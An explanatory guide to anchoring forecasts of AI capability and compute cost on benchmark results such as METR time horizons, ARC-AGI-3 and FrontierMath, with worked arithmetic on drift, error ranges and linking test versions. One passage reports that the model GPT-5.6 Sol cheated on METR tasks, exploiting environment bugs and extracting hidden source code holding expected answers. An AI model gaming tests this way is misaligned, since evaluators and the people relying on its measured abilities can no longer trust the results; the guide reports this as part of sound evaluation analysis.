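# Anchoring forecasts of AI capability and compute cost to recent benchmark results and deals

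## What it means to anchor a forecast

People who forecast AI mostly want to know how capable AI systems will be at some later date and what the computing behind them will cost. No settled theory predicts either from first principles, so forecasters usually take the latest test result or price, estimate how fast it has been changing, and project that trend forward. The starting number is the anchor, and the result is an anchored forecast.

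Four kinds of number come up often in this work. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to test AI models, and a model's score is usually the percentage it solves. A time horizon measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. AI chips usually rent by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one chip (a graphics processing unit) for one hour. The token price is what an AI company charges for the text its model reads and writes, usually quoted per million tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one.

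### The four parts and the formula

An anchored forecast has a target quantity, an anchor, a drift and an error range.

The target quantity is the exact measure being forecast, with its date and conditions. "AI coding ability next year" is too vague, because two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the forecast came true. "The highest 50% time horizon that a named evaluator publishes before the end of 2027" is much more precise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers that shows how much wording can matter. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, though the two phrases sound similar. The review also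 finds that even people who share a definition and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

The anchor is the most recent measurement or price of the target quantity, or of something close to it. The drift is the average change per unit of time that the forecaster adds to the anchor. The error range is the interval that the forecaster expects to contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 80%.

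For anything that grows or shrinks by percentages, the central forecast is:

log(forecast) = log(anchor) + drift × time

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses this formula to forecast the cost of technologies. It estimates drift as the average yearly change in the log of the cost. The intermediate values cancel out of that average, so the estimate depends only on the first and last data points in the chosen window. An unusual value at either end changes the slope of the forecast, and an unusual last value also shifts its starting point, because the last point is the anchor. Choosing the length of the window is a separate and difficult decision.

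### Doubling times and the log scale

Forecasters often state drift as a doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. Dividing 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the doubling time gives the drift.

In an invented example, a model has a time horizon of two hours, horizons double every four months, and the target date is ten months away. Ten months is 2.5 doublings, so the forecast is 2 × 2^2.5, or about 11.3 hours. The formula gives the same answer in minutes. The natural log of 120 minutes is 4.79, and a drift of 0.693 / 4 = 0.173 per month adds 1.73 over ten months. The sum is 6.52, and e^6.52 is about 679 minutes (own arithmetic).

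Falling prices work the same way, with a negative drift and a halving time. Farmer and Lafond estimate yearly drifts of −0.50 for transistors, −0.10 for solar modules and −0.02 for milk in the United States, which correspond to halving times of about 1.4, 7 and 35 years (own arithmetic). A log drift is close to the percentage change only when it is small. A drift of −0.10 means a fall of 9.5% a year, close enough to 10% for most purposes, but a drift of −0.50 means a fall of 39%, since e^−0.5 is 0.61.

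Logs are useful because they turn steady percentage growth into a straight line. On an ordinary scale that growth curves upward, so a straight-line forecast comes out too low. In the invented case, the horizon rose from one hour to two over the last four months. Adding the same quarter of an hour per month for another ten months gives 4.5 hours, less than half of what steady percentage growth gives. Logs also turn errors into ratios. If a $2 price might halve or double, the range runs from $1 to $4, and a range built this way can't go below zero.

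Converting the log forecast back into dollars gives the median outcome, as Farmer and Lafond point out, and the average is higher because a few very large outcomes pull it up. This difference matters to anyone setting a budget. Benchmark percentages don't fit this method as they stand, because a score of 60% can't double.

### Anchoring as a bias

Psychologists use the word "anchoring" for the mistake of keeping an estimate too close to the number it started from. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, reported an experiment in which people estimated percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100, said whether the true figure was higher or lower, and then moved up or down from that number to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from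 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

A less famous experiment in the same article is closer to forecasting growth. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated from there, but not nearly far enough.

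Anchoring also tends to make error ranges too narrow, because people start from their best estimate and don't move far enough from it. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time missed it about 30% of the time. They also compared two ways of asking for probabilities. One group named values that they thought the truth had a 10% chance of passing, and it passed them 24% of the time. A second group was given such values and estimated the odds. They erred in the other direction, assigning an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. A forecaster can easily use both methods, by setting a range and then estimating how likely the outcome is to pass each end.

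Both the method and the bias begin with an anchor. The method requires a starting number that is relevant to the target, and it uses data to set the size of the adjustment rather than a feeling of having moved far enough. The wheel's number had no bearing on the target, and the students did not use data to decide how far to adjust. Starting from an anchor can still be reasonable, and the abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes this and the other mental shortcuts in the article as "usually effective".

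*Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices* (Campbell and Sharpe, 2007) tests whether professional forecasters still adjust too little when their anchors are relevant. It uses surveys of economic forecasters for ten monthly US series, including consumer confidence and retail sales, from the early 1990s to March 2006. If forecasters stay too close to recent figures, outcomes will tend to fall on the far side of the forecast from those figures. The gap between the forecast and the recent figures will then predict the error.

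The pull toward earlier values was statistically significant in eight of the ten series. For consumer confidence, Campbell and Sharpe calculate that forecasters put roughly 40% of the weight on the previous month's value and 60% on an unbiased expectation. If last month's index was 100 and the unbiased expectation was 110, the published forecast would be about 106 (own arithmetic). For retail sales, the weight on the old value was about 20%, and the gap explained a quarter of the variance in the forecast errors.

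Hess and Orbe (2011), in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, put this apparently strong evidence to a harder test. They corrected the forecasts of 23 series for the apparent bias, using only information available at the time. The correction significantly improved the forecasts for two series and significantly worsened them for two others. They argue that the original test is misleading because it considers only a series' own past values, while analysts also read other economic news, and they show that the analysts beat purely statistical models on every series. But the analysts may still be too cautious, because Hess and Orbe's algebra implies that the part of the measured bias they attribute to other news is generally positive when analysts adjust their forecasts by less than that news warrants.

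The dispute has continued, and *Exceeding Expectations* (Birz, Dutta and Yu, 2015) again finds anchoring in economic survey forecasts. Jeff Fuhrer, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, suggests that staying close to the last median forecast may be a sensible shortcut for people who don't know how the economy works, because that median pools what many others know. The failed correction is the most useful result here for a working forecaster. Errors that looked predictable in hindsight mostly could not be corrected in advance, so suspecting that you adjusted too little is not enough reason to add a standard correction to every forecast.

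### The baselines a forecast has to beat

The simplest forecast, called the naive forecast, is that the next value will equal the last one. Adding the average past change gives a random walk with drift, which is the formula above. In a random walk, each value equals the previous value plus a random shock that has a permanent effect. If a series behaves this way, its latest value already includes every past shock, and older values are useful only for estimating the drift and the size of the shocks.

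The alternative is to fit a trend line through all the data and read the forecast off the line. That makes sense if shocks are temporary, so that a series that jumps above its trend later falls back to it. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest value gave more accurate forecasts of technology costs on average, especially over short periods.

They tested the method by hindcasting. For 53 technologies, from chemicals to computer memory, they pretended to stand at each past year in turn, estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes, and compared the forecast with what happened. This gave more than 6,000 forecasts over periods of up to 20 years. They also derived how fast the errors should grow. With m past changes and a forecast τ years ahead, and with errors measured in units of the typical yearly shock, the mean squared error should be:

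(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first τ reflects new shocks accumulating. The τ²/m term reflects error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. The typical error five years out is about 4.5 times the typical yearly shock with five past changes, and about 2.8 times with sixteen (own arithmetic). The formula requires more than three past changes, and a new benchmark may well not have that many.

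The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but their mean square was about twice as large as it implies. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to shocks that tend to be followed by others in the same direction, and they widen the forecast range to account for this. They expected solar module prices to keep falling by about 10% a year from 2013, but still gave a probability of about 5% that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013.

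These results may not carry over to AI. The data are unit costs, mostly yearly, and include no measures of what a technology can do. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because they showed no significant improvement over the full period. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop, so the method may look somewhat better in the test than it would have in use.

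Even so, these baselines are hard enough to beat that forecasting researchers routinely include them. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest to predict 42,840 series of Walmart sales. The organisers used the naive forecast and its seasonal version as the simplest benchmarks. Their most accurate benchmark was exponential smoothing, which is only slightly more complex and averages past values, giving recent ones more weight. Only 7.5% of the teams beat it. The textbook chapter *Some simple forecasting methods* notes that a simple method of this sort is sometimes the best available.

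To run the comparison, a forecaster holds back the latest part of the data. *Simple forecasting models*, a set of teaching notes from Duke University, gives the example of a series with 100 observations. The forecaster fits a random walk with drift to the first 80 and checks its forecasts against the last 20. The forecaster then tests a more elaborate model the same way, and if it doesn't do better, there is little reason to prefer it.

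### The order of work

A forecaster first defines the target quantity, since nothing else can be checked without it. The next step is to check that the anchor, a score or price, measures what it appears to measure, under conditions that match the target. If it does, the forecaster projects it forward with a drift and compares the projection with similar past cases. Those cases may show that such trends often slow down or break, and their spread helps set the error range. The forecaster then revises the forecast as new results arrive, and eventually has to replace the anchor because it is too old or the process behind it has changed.

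## Checking a benchmark result before using it as an anchor

A benchmark score depends on the model, the version of the test, the harness (the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory during the test), the computing and attempts allowed, the scoring rule and the date. If any of these differs between the anchor and the target quantity, the forecast has an error in its starting point.

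Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes this as an equation, which in simplified form is:

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Y is the published score, and θ is the model's underlying ability. h turns ability into a score, and each version of each benchmark has its own h. p is the prompts and agent setup, r is the computing budget, j is the judge or scoring procedure, and ε is noise. Costa uses the equation to list everything that could have moved a score and doesn't try to estimate the terms. A forecaster sees only Y, so a higher Y may come from a more able model or from a change in one of the other terms.

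The table uses that list as a checklist for a result from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In January 2026, METR reported a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model.

| Part of the score | What to ask | Opus 4.5's 320 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which exact model and version? | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Test version | Which tasks, and have they changed since? | Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks |
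| Harness | What software ran the test? | METR's agent setup, running on the open-source framework Inspect |
| Budget | How many attempts, and how much text and time? | Several attempts per task, with token and time limits |
| Scoring rule | What counts as a success? | Pass or fail on each task, with cheating as a fail |
| Date | Has the evaluator revised its analysis since? | January 2026, before a correction in March |
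| Noise | How wide is the published interval? | 170 to 729 minutes (95%) |

### The scoring rule

To measure time horizons, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. The AI model then attempts each task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so it depends on what METR accepts as a success.

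Checking the result mattered a great deal for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

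METR's standard rule is to mark cheating attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings (own arithmetic). If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

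The interval around 71 hours is so wide because METR discarded the cheating attempts, which left it with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. The two higher figures come from extrapolating a curve into a range with almost no data.

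The 11.3-hour figure is the better anchor for forecasting METR's published horizons because it follows METR's usual rule. It may still understate what the model can do, since it counts cheated tasks as failures and the model might have been able to solve some of them honestly. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A forecaster can instead anchor on a different model with a more robust result.

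### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which favours no particular company. It scored 99.9%, 37 points higher, on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context (the text it has available as it works).

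Both scores are correct, but they suit different purposes. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure, so it is the one to use for comparing models. The other may be closer to what a developer can get from the model with OpenAI's own tools. In July, ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. From that score, the best result rose by about 33 points on the Standard harness. A forecaster who used the 99.9% instead would see a rise of about 70 points, more than half of it from the change of harness (own arithmetic).

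The effect is usually smaller, and it doesn't always go the same way. When METR moved from its own test software, Vivaria, to Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3, another OpenAI model, had significantly different success rates under the two, and both did better under Vivaria. No single correction factor would convert results from one harness to the other.

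METR's horizons don't come from one fixed harness either. Before the main test, METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks and picks a suitable agent setup for it. Afterwards, it checks whether the model had enough tokens, since too few can make it look weaker than it is. A fixed harness makes comparisons cleaner, but it can hold back a model that works better with other tools. The definition of the target quantity has to specify whether the forecast will be settled by a score from a fixed harness or from a setup chosen for each model.

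### The task set

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The update reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score on the original set was about 5% in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set.

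The correction can't explain a rise that large, but it could easily account for a small one. Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 problems and scores 40%. If the evaluator then removes seven flawed problems that the model had failed, the same 20 correct answers score 46.5%. Errors can also hide progress. If ten of the 50 official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 80%, and a forecaster who sees scores level off there might conclude that AI progress has stalled. Both examples are my own arithmetic with invented numbers.

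The cleanest solution is to use only scores from the corrected version, but this requires the evaluator to have retested the older models, and often it can't retest all of them. When METR moved from version 1.0 of its suite to version 1.1, it produced new estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

### The analysis

Scores can change even when the test and the model's answers stay the same. In February 2026 METR reported a 50% time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of six to nearly 98 hours, according to the website Aigazine. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the estimate by about 17% (own arithmetic) to 11 hours 59 minutes.

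METR (2026) explains the mistake in a post on its modelling assumptions. The fitted curve has this form:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure penalized large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. Strong models succeed at most of the tasks, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons came out too long. Weak models' horizons tended to come out too short. The mistake would therefore have made the horizon appear to grow slightly faster than it did.

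Choices that aren't mistakes can matter even more. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without a few odd failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

The figure drops to 7 hours 11 minutes if only METR's private tasks are counted. Almost all of the drop comes from a few public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

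The estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates in a noisy list are probably too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough adjustment for this gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain.

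Most of these alternatives lower the recent 50% horizons but stay inside the published intervals. They matter little for forecasting the next number METR will publish by its current method, but someone who wants to know what Opus 4.6 can actually do should probably treat 12 hours as on the high side.

Corrections like this one also make it risky to copy an anchor from an old article. Before fitting a trend, the forecaster should download the whole series again, so that every value comes from the same analysis. Comparing the old 14.5-hour figure with a later model's corrected horizon would understate growth by about 0.28 doublings, or roughly a month if horizons double every four months (own arithmetic).

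### Linking two versions of a test

When an evaluator changes its tasks, a forecaster can try to put old and new scores on one scale. This is called linking, and it uses models that took both versions. METR's move from version 1.0 to 1.1 is a good example, because the task set changed a lot. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more went from 14 to 31, although METR had timed humans on only five of those 31. Seven models have a published horizon on both versions:

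| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The forecaster takes the base-2 logarithm of every value, so that one unit is one doubling, and fits a straight line that predicts the new values from the old:

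log₂(new) = α + β × log₂(old)

This β is the slope of the line, not the steepness of METR's success curve. If the slope is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same amount, so the anchor has to move but the growth rate doesn't change. If the slope is above 1, the new version widens the differences between models, and the growth rate changes as well.

For these seven models, the slope is about 1.26 and α is about −1.53. Two models whose horizons differ by a factor of 4 on the old version would differ by a factor of about 5.7 on the new one. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a ratio of 1.26 (own arithmetic), which matches the slope.

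The line can also estimate a missing figure. Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of 114 minutes on version 1.0 and has no published figure on version 1.1, where the formula predicts about 136 minutes. But the seven points scatter around the line, and a 95% range for a single new model runs from about 65 to 280 minutes (own arithmetic). The converted value can serve as an early point in a trend, but it would be a poor anchor.

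Costa finds a slope of 1.206 for the same change of version, also from seven models, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. The difference from 1.26 may come from METR's March correction, since Costa took the newer figures from METR's site in August. Leaving out one model at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. The fit treats the old scores as exact, and noise in them usually pulls a slope towards zero, so the true slope could be larger.

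A second comparison uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. Scores are percentages, so the forecaster has to choose a scale. A common choice is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For six models that took both tests, Costa finds a slope of 0.976 on the logit scale, 1.312 on plain percentages and 1.984 on the logarithm of the percentage. Depending on the scale, a forecaster can read the same data as a constant shift or as a large change in the spacing between models.

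For example, suppose a harder test divides every model's odds by four. A model at 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which become 1 to 1, or 50%. A model at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Both models shift by the same amount in logits, but the gap between them grows from 10 percentage points to 19 (own arithmetic). Costa considers the logit a natural choice for scores with a floor and a ceiling, but not the only correct one. He also points out that MMLU-Pro has different questions, more demanding reasoning and a different set of answer options, so it isn't simply a new edition of MMLU.

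Six or seven models are too few to reliably detect small differences in slope. Costa calculates that both comparisons reach 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, only when the slope differs from 1 by about 0.25. For the MMLU pair, the power at the observed slope of 0.976 is about 6%. That slope is therefore weak evidence that the spacing stayed the same, especially as its interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159. Detecting a difference of 0.10 would take about 31 shared models for METR's suite and 23 for MMLU, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same.

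Linking also can't remove errors that both versions share. In Costa's record of public evidence, 52 of 71 quantitative results (73.2%) come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. By a standard measure of concentration, that is equivalent to having fewer than two equally represented sources. If METR's tasks suit AI models unusually well, all 52 results will be too high, and averaging them won't help. Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and its 62 AI systems are a selected sample, so the exact percentage is weak evidence about AI evaluation as a whole. But a forecast based mainly on METR's horizons is still exposed to any error those horizons share.

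METR published another update to its suite in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecast that starts from a version 1.1 horizon but will be judged by the updated tasks needs a new link between the two versions, and the slope between versions 1.0 and 1.1 can't be used to predict that link.

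### Turning a published interval into an error term

Farmer and Lafond's error formula treats the latest value as exact. That may be reasonable for the price of a solar module, but a time horizon is an estimate with a wide interval. In January, a main author of the time horizon work, writing for METR (2026), warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

The published interval can be used to estimate the missing error term. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The upper end is 4.29 times the lower, or 2.10 doublings. In a normal distribution, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is 2.10 / 3.92, or about 0.54 doublings. The table shows the same calculation for other horizons, including the corrected one for Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to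 66 hours for that horizon.

| Estimate | 95% interval | Standard deviation in doublings (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, version 1.0 | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 0.90 |
| Opus 4.5, version 1.1 | 170 to 729 minutes | 0.54 |
| Opus 4.6, before the correction | 6 to 98 hours | 1.03 |
| Opus 4.6, after the correction | 5 to 66 hours | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure | 5 to 40 hours | 0.77 |
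| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2.49 |

Adding more long tasks to the suite made the estimate for Opus 4.5 much more precise, but the stronger Opus 4.6 was again close to the limit of what the suite could measure. The estimate for the newest model is therefore often the least precise anchor, even though it is the most up to date.

A precise starting point matters most in a short-range forecast. If the errors are independent, the forecaster combines them by adding the squares of their standard deviations and taking the square root. Suppose all other errors over the next year have a standard deviation of 1 doubling. Adding the anchor's 0.54 raises the total only to 1.14. Over two months, with other errors of 0.3, the total is 0.62, and most of it comes from the anchor (own arithmetic).

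METR's interval shows how far the result might move with a different set of tasks, which may not be the uncertainty that matters for the forecast. METR builds it by repeatedly drawing a random selection of task families, tasks and attempts from its data and recalculating the horizon each time. If the next model faces the same tasks, part of that error affects both models and cancels when the forecaster compares them. But the interval leaves out error from the choice of harness, the treatment of cheating and the noise in human task times. The forecaster has to widen the range by judgement to cover these, or shift its centre where the likely direction of the error is known.

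Many benchmark scores come without a confidence interval. For a score p on n problems, a rough standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that scores 60% on 43 problems, the size of the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, has a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points, so its 95% range is roughly 45% to 75% (own arithmetic).

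## Projecting capability from a recent result

To project an anchor forward, a forecaster needs a growth rate, which depends on the models and years used to estimate it. In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for its 50% time horizon, all from largely the same data: 196.5 days counting from 2019, 130.8 days from 2023 and 88.6 days from 2024. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, the horizon after one year would be about 19, 37 or 93 hours, respectively (own arithmetic).

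### Which models to include

Most capability trends use only frontier models, meaning those that set a record when they came out. Of the 14 models that METR re-estimated in January, 11 were in this group. Using only frontier models is the right choice for forecasting the best result of any model. Including every model gives more data, but companies also release small, cheap models, and if those make up a growing share of releases, the average will rise more slowly than the best score. The trend for all models suits forecasts of what a typical or inexpensive model will do.

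A single company's trend can also mislead. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that much of Anthropic's recent acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the frontier. A company that starts behind can grow faster than the frontier only until it catches up.

Using only record-setters introduces a small bias, because a model is more likely to set a record if its measurement happened to come out too high. The bias probably makes the slope slightly too steep, rather than just raising the whole line, because the newest models have the noisiest measurements. The standard deviation is about 0.37 doublings for o3, from April 2025, and 0.95 for Opus 4.6 (own arithmetic from METR's intervals).

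Publication delays have the opposite effect. METR warns that it may take some time to measure a new model and may skip some releases entirely, so a trend fitted to release dates overestimates the highest *published* horizon on a given day. With a four-month doubling time, a one-month delay lowers the forecast by about 16% (own arithmetic).

### Which years to include

The table compares METR's doubling times, in days, for the two versions of its task suite.

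| Models released since | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Growth per year at the version 1.1 rate (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17 times |

The stability in the first row is less reassuring than it looks, because its two figures share their earliest points. METR didn't retest the oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and reused their version 1.0 horizons instead.

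A long window averages out noise and gives a more precise estimate of the drift than a short one, provided that the process behind the numbers hasn't changed. That is a lot to assume here. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and METR would have needed to change its agent software significantly just to run the model on the new setup. It is unclear why the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3 should be a good guide to progress in 2027.

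A short window avoids this problem but has few data points, so one unusual model near either end can change the slope a lot. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. That uncertainty alone gives a one-year forecast of anywhere from 26 to 57 hours (own arithmetic). METR gives no interval for the window since 2024.

A forecaster who sees the chart before choosing the window may also be tempted to start it where the line begins to look steep. The best protection is to fix a rule in advance, such as "the last three years", and to report what other windows would have given.

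The choice of tasks also affects the drift. METR thinks the tasks it added in version 1.1 probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different trends.

Errors in the human task times seem to matter less for the drift than for the anchor. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in those times through METR's whole calculation. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. An error that affects every model equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would change the slope.

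### Fitting the line

METR's January post includes version 1.1 horizons for seven models that set a record when they came out. The forecaster takes the base-2 logarithm of each horizon and uses least squares to fit a straight line against release date.

| Model | Released | Horizon (minutes) | log₂ | Fitted line | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.81 | 0.61 | +1.20 |
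| GPT-4 (1106) | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.85 | 2.42 | −0.57 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | 2.32 | 3.87 | −1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 60 | 5.91 | 6.06 | −0.15 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 6.92 | 6.45 | +0.47 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 7.74 | 7.31 | +0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 8.32 | 8.15 | +0.17 |

The slope is 0.00765 doublings per day, or one doubling every 131 days (own arithmetic). This is nearly identical to METR's figure for the same period, though METR used more models and the match is partly luck. Calculating the growth rate from only the first and last models gives a doubling time of 151 days. The first model, GPT-4, has a horizon well above the fitted line, so starting from it makes later growth look slower.

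The forecaster can project from Opus 4.5's measured 320 minutes or from the trend line, which passes through 284 minutes on the day of the model's release. Farmer and Lafond's tests on technology costs favoured starting from the latest value. Their argument applies if Opus 4.5 really was ahead of trend and later models will build on its lead. But if its measurement was high by chance, that error won't carry over to the next model, and the trend line is the better starting point.

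When the anchor is noisy, the best starting point is usually between the trend value and the measured result. If real departures from the trend are about as large as the measurement errors, the forecaster can start halfway between the two values on the log scale, at about 301 minutes. The difference between 284 and 320 minutes is only 0.17 doublings, so the choice of starting point affects the forecast far less than the choice of window.

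### A backtest on Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. METR published its three doubling times between the two releases, so a forecaster could have used them to predict Opus 4.6's horizon.

| Doubling time (days) | Forecast from 320 minutes | Measured | Miss (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 | 414 | 719 | 0.80 |
| 130.8 | 471 | 719 | 0.61 |
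| 88.6 | 566 | 719 | 0.34 |

All three forecasts were too low, and the one using the fastest rate came closest (own arithmetic). The measurements are too noisy to show that the shortest window is best. If the errors for the two models were independent, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 doublings. The true figure is smaller because both models faced largely the same tasks, but even the largest of the three misses is unremarkable given the noise.

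METR's March correction also came after the 320-minute figure and before the 719-minute one. If it lowered the Opus 4.5 estimate by a hypothetical 10%, the forecasts would fall to 373, 424 and 510 minutes and miss by more.

A single backtest like this can show that a drift is badly wrong, but it can't rank three plausible ones. To rank them, the forecaster would have to repeat the backtest from many starting dates, as Farmer and Lafond did with technology costs, and time horizons don't yet have enough history for that.

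### How error grows with distance

In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the variance of the forecast error grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of steps forecast ahead and m is the number of past steps used to estimate the trend. The seven models above give six past steps (m = 6), which average 5.4 months each. The typical shock per step is about 1.03 doublings, after removing the average growth and allowing for the unequal gaps between releases.

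A forecast one year ahead covers 2.22 steps (τ = 2.22), so:

τ + τ²/m = 2.22 + 2.22²/6 = 2.22 + 0.82 = 3.04

The standard deviation after one year is 1.03 × √3.04, or about 1.8 doublings. With only six past changes, an 80% range extends about 1.48 standard deviations on each side, compared with 1.28 for a large sample. That is 2.6 doublings each way, or a factor of about 6. At the average rate of one doubling every 151 days, the central forecast is 28 hours, with a range of about 4.5 to 180 hours (all own arithmetic).

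The lower end is below the 5.3 hours that Opus 4.5 had already reached. It should be raised to 5.3 hours, because a record can't fall unless the evaluator revises it. The calculation also treats measurement noise as permanent progress or decline, which makes the range too wide. Still, a realistic one-year range for the time horizon covers more than a factor of ten, so a forecast of "37 hours" without a range is far more precise than the data can support.

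One year ahead, most of the forecast variance comes from new shocks. The drift term becomes as large as the shock term when the forecast horizon τ equals the length of the data window m, which is 2.7 years here. At longer horizons, the choice of window matters more than new shocks.

### METR's November 2026 update

The January figures illustrate the method, but new forecasts should use the current horizons and doubling time from the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. Its appendices include diagnostics for the time horizon and a modelling method called MCI. Forecasters should record which method produced any number they take from the update, since time-horizon and MCI estimates may not be interchangeable.

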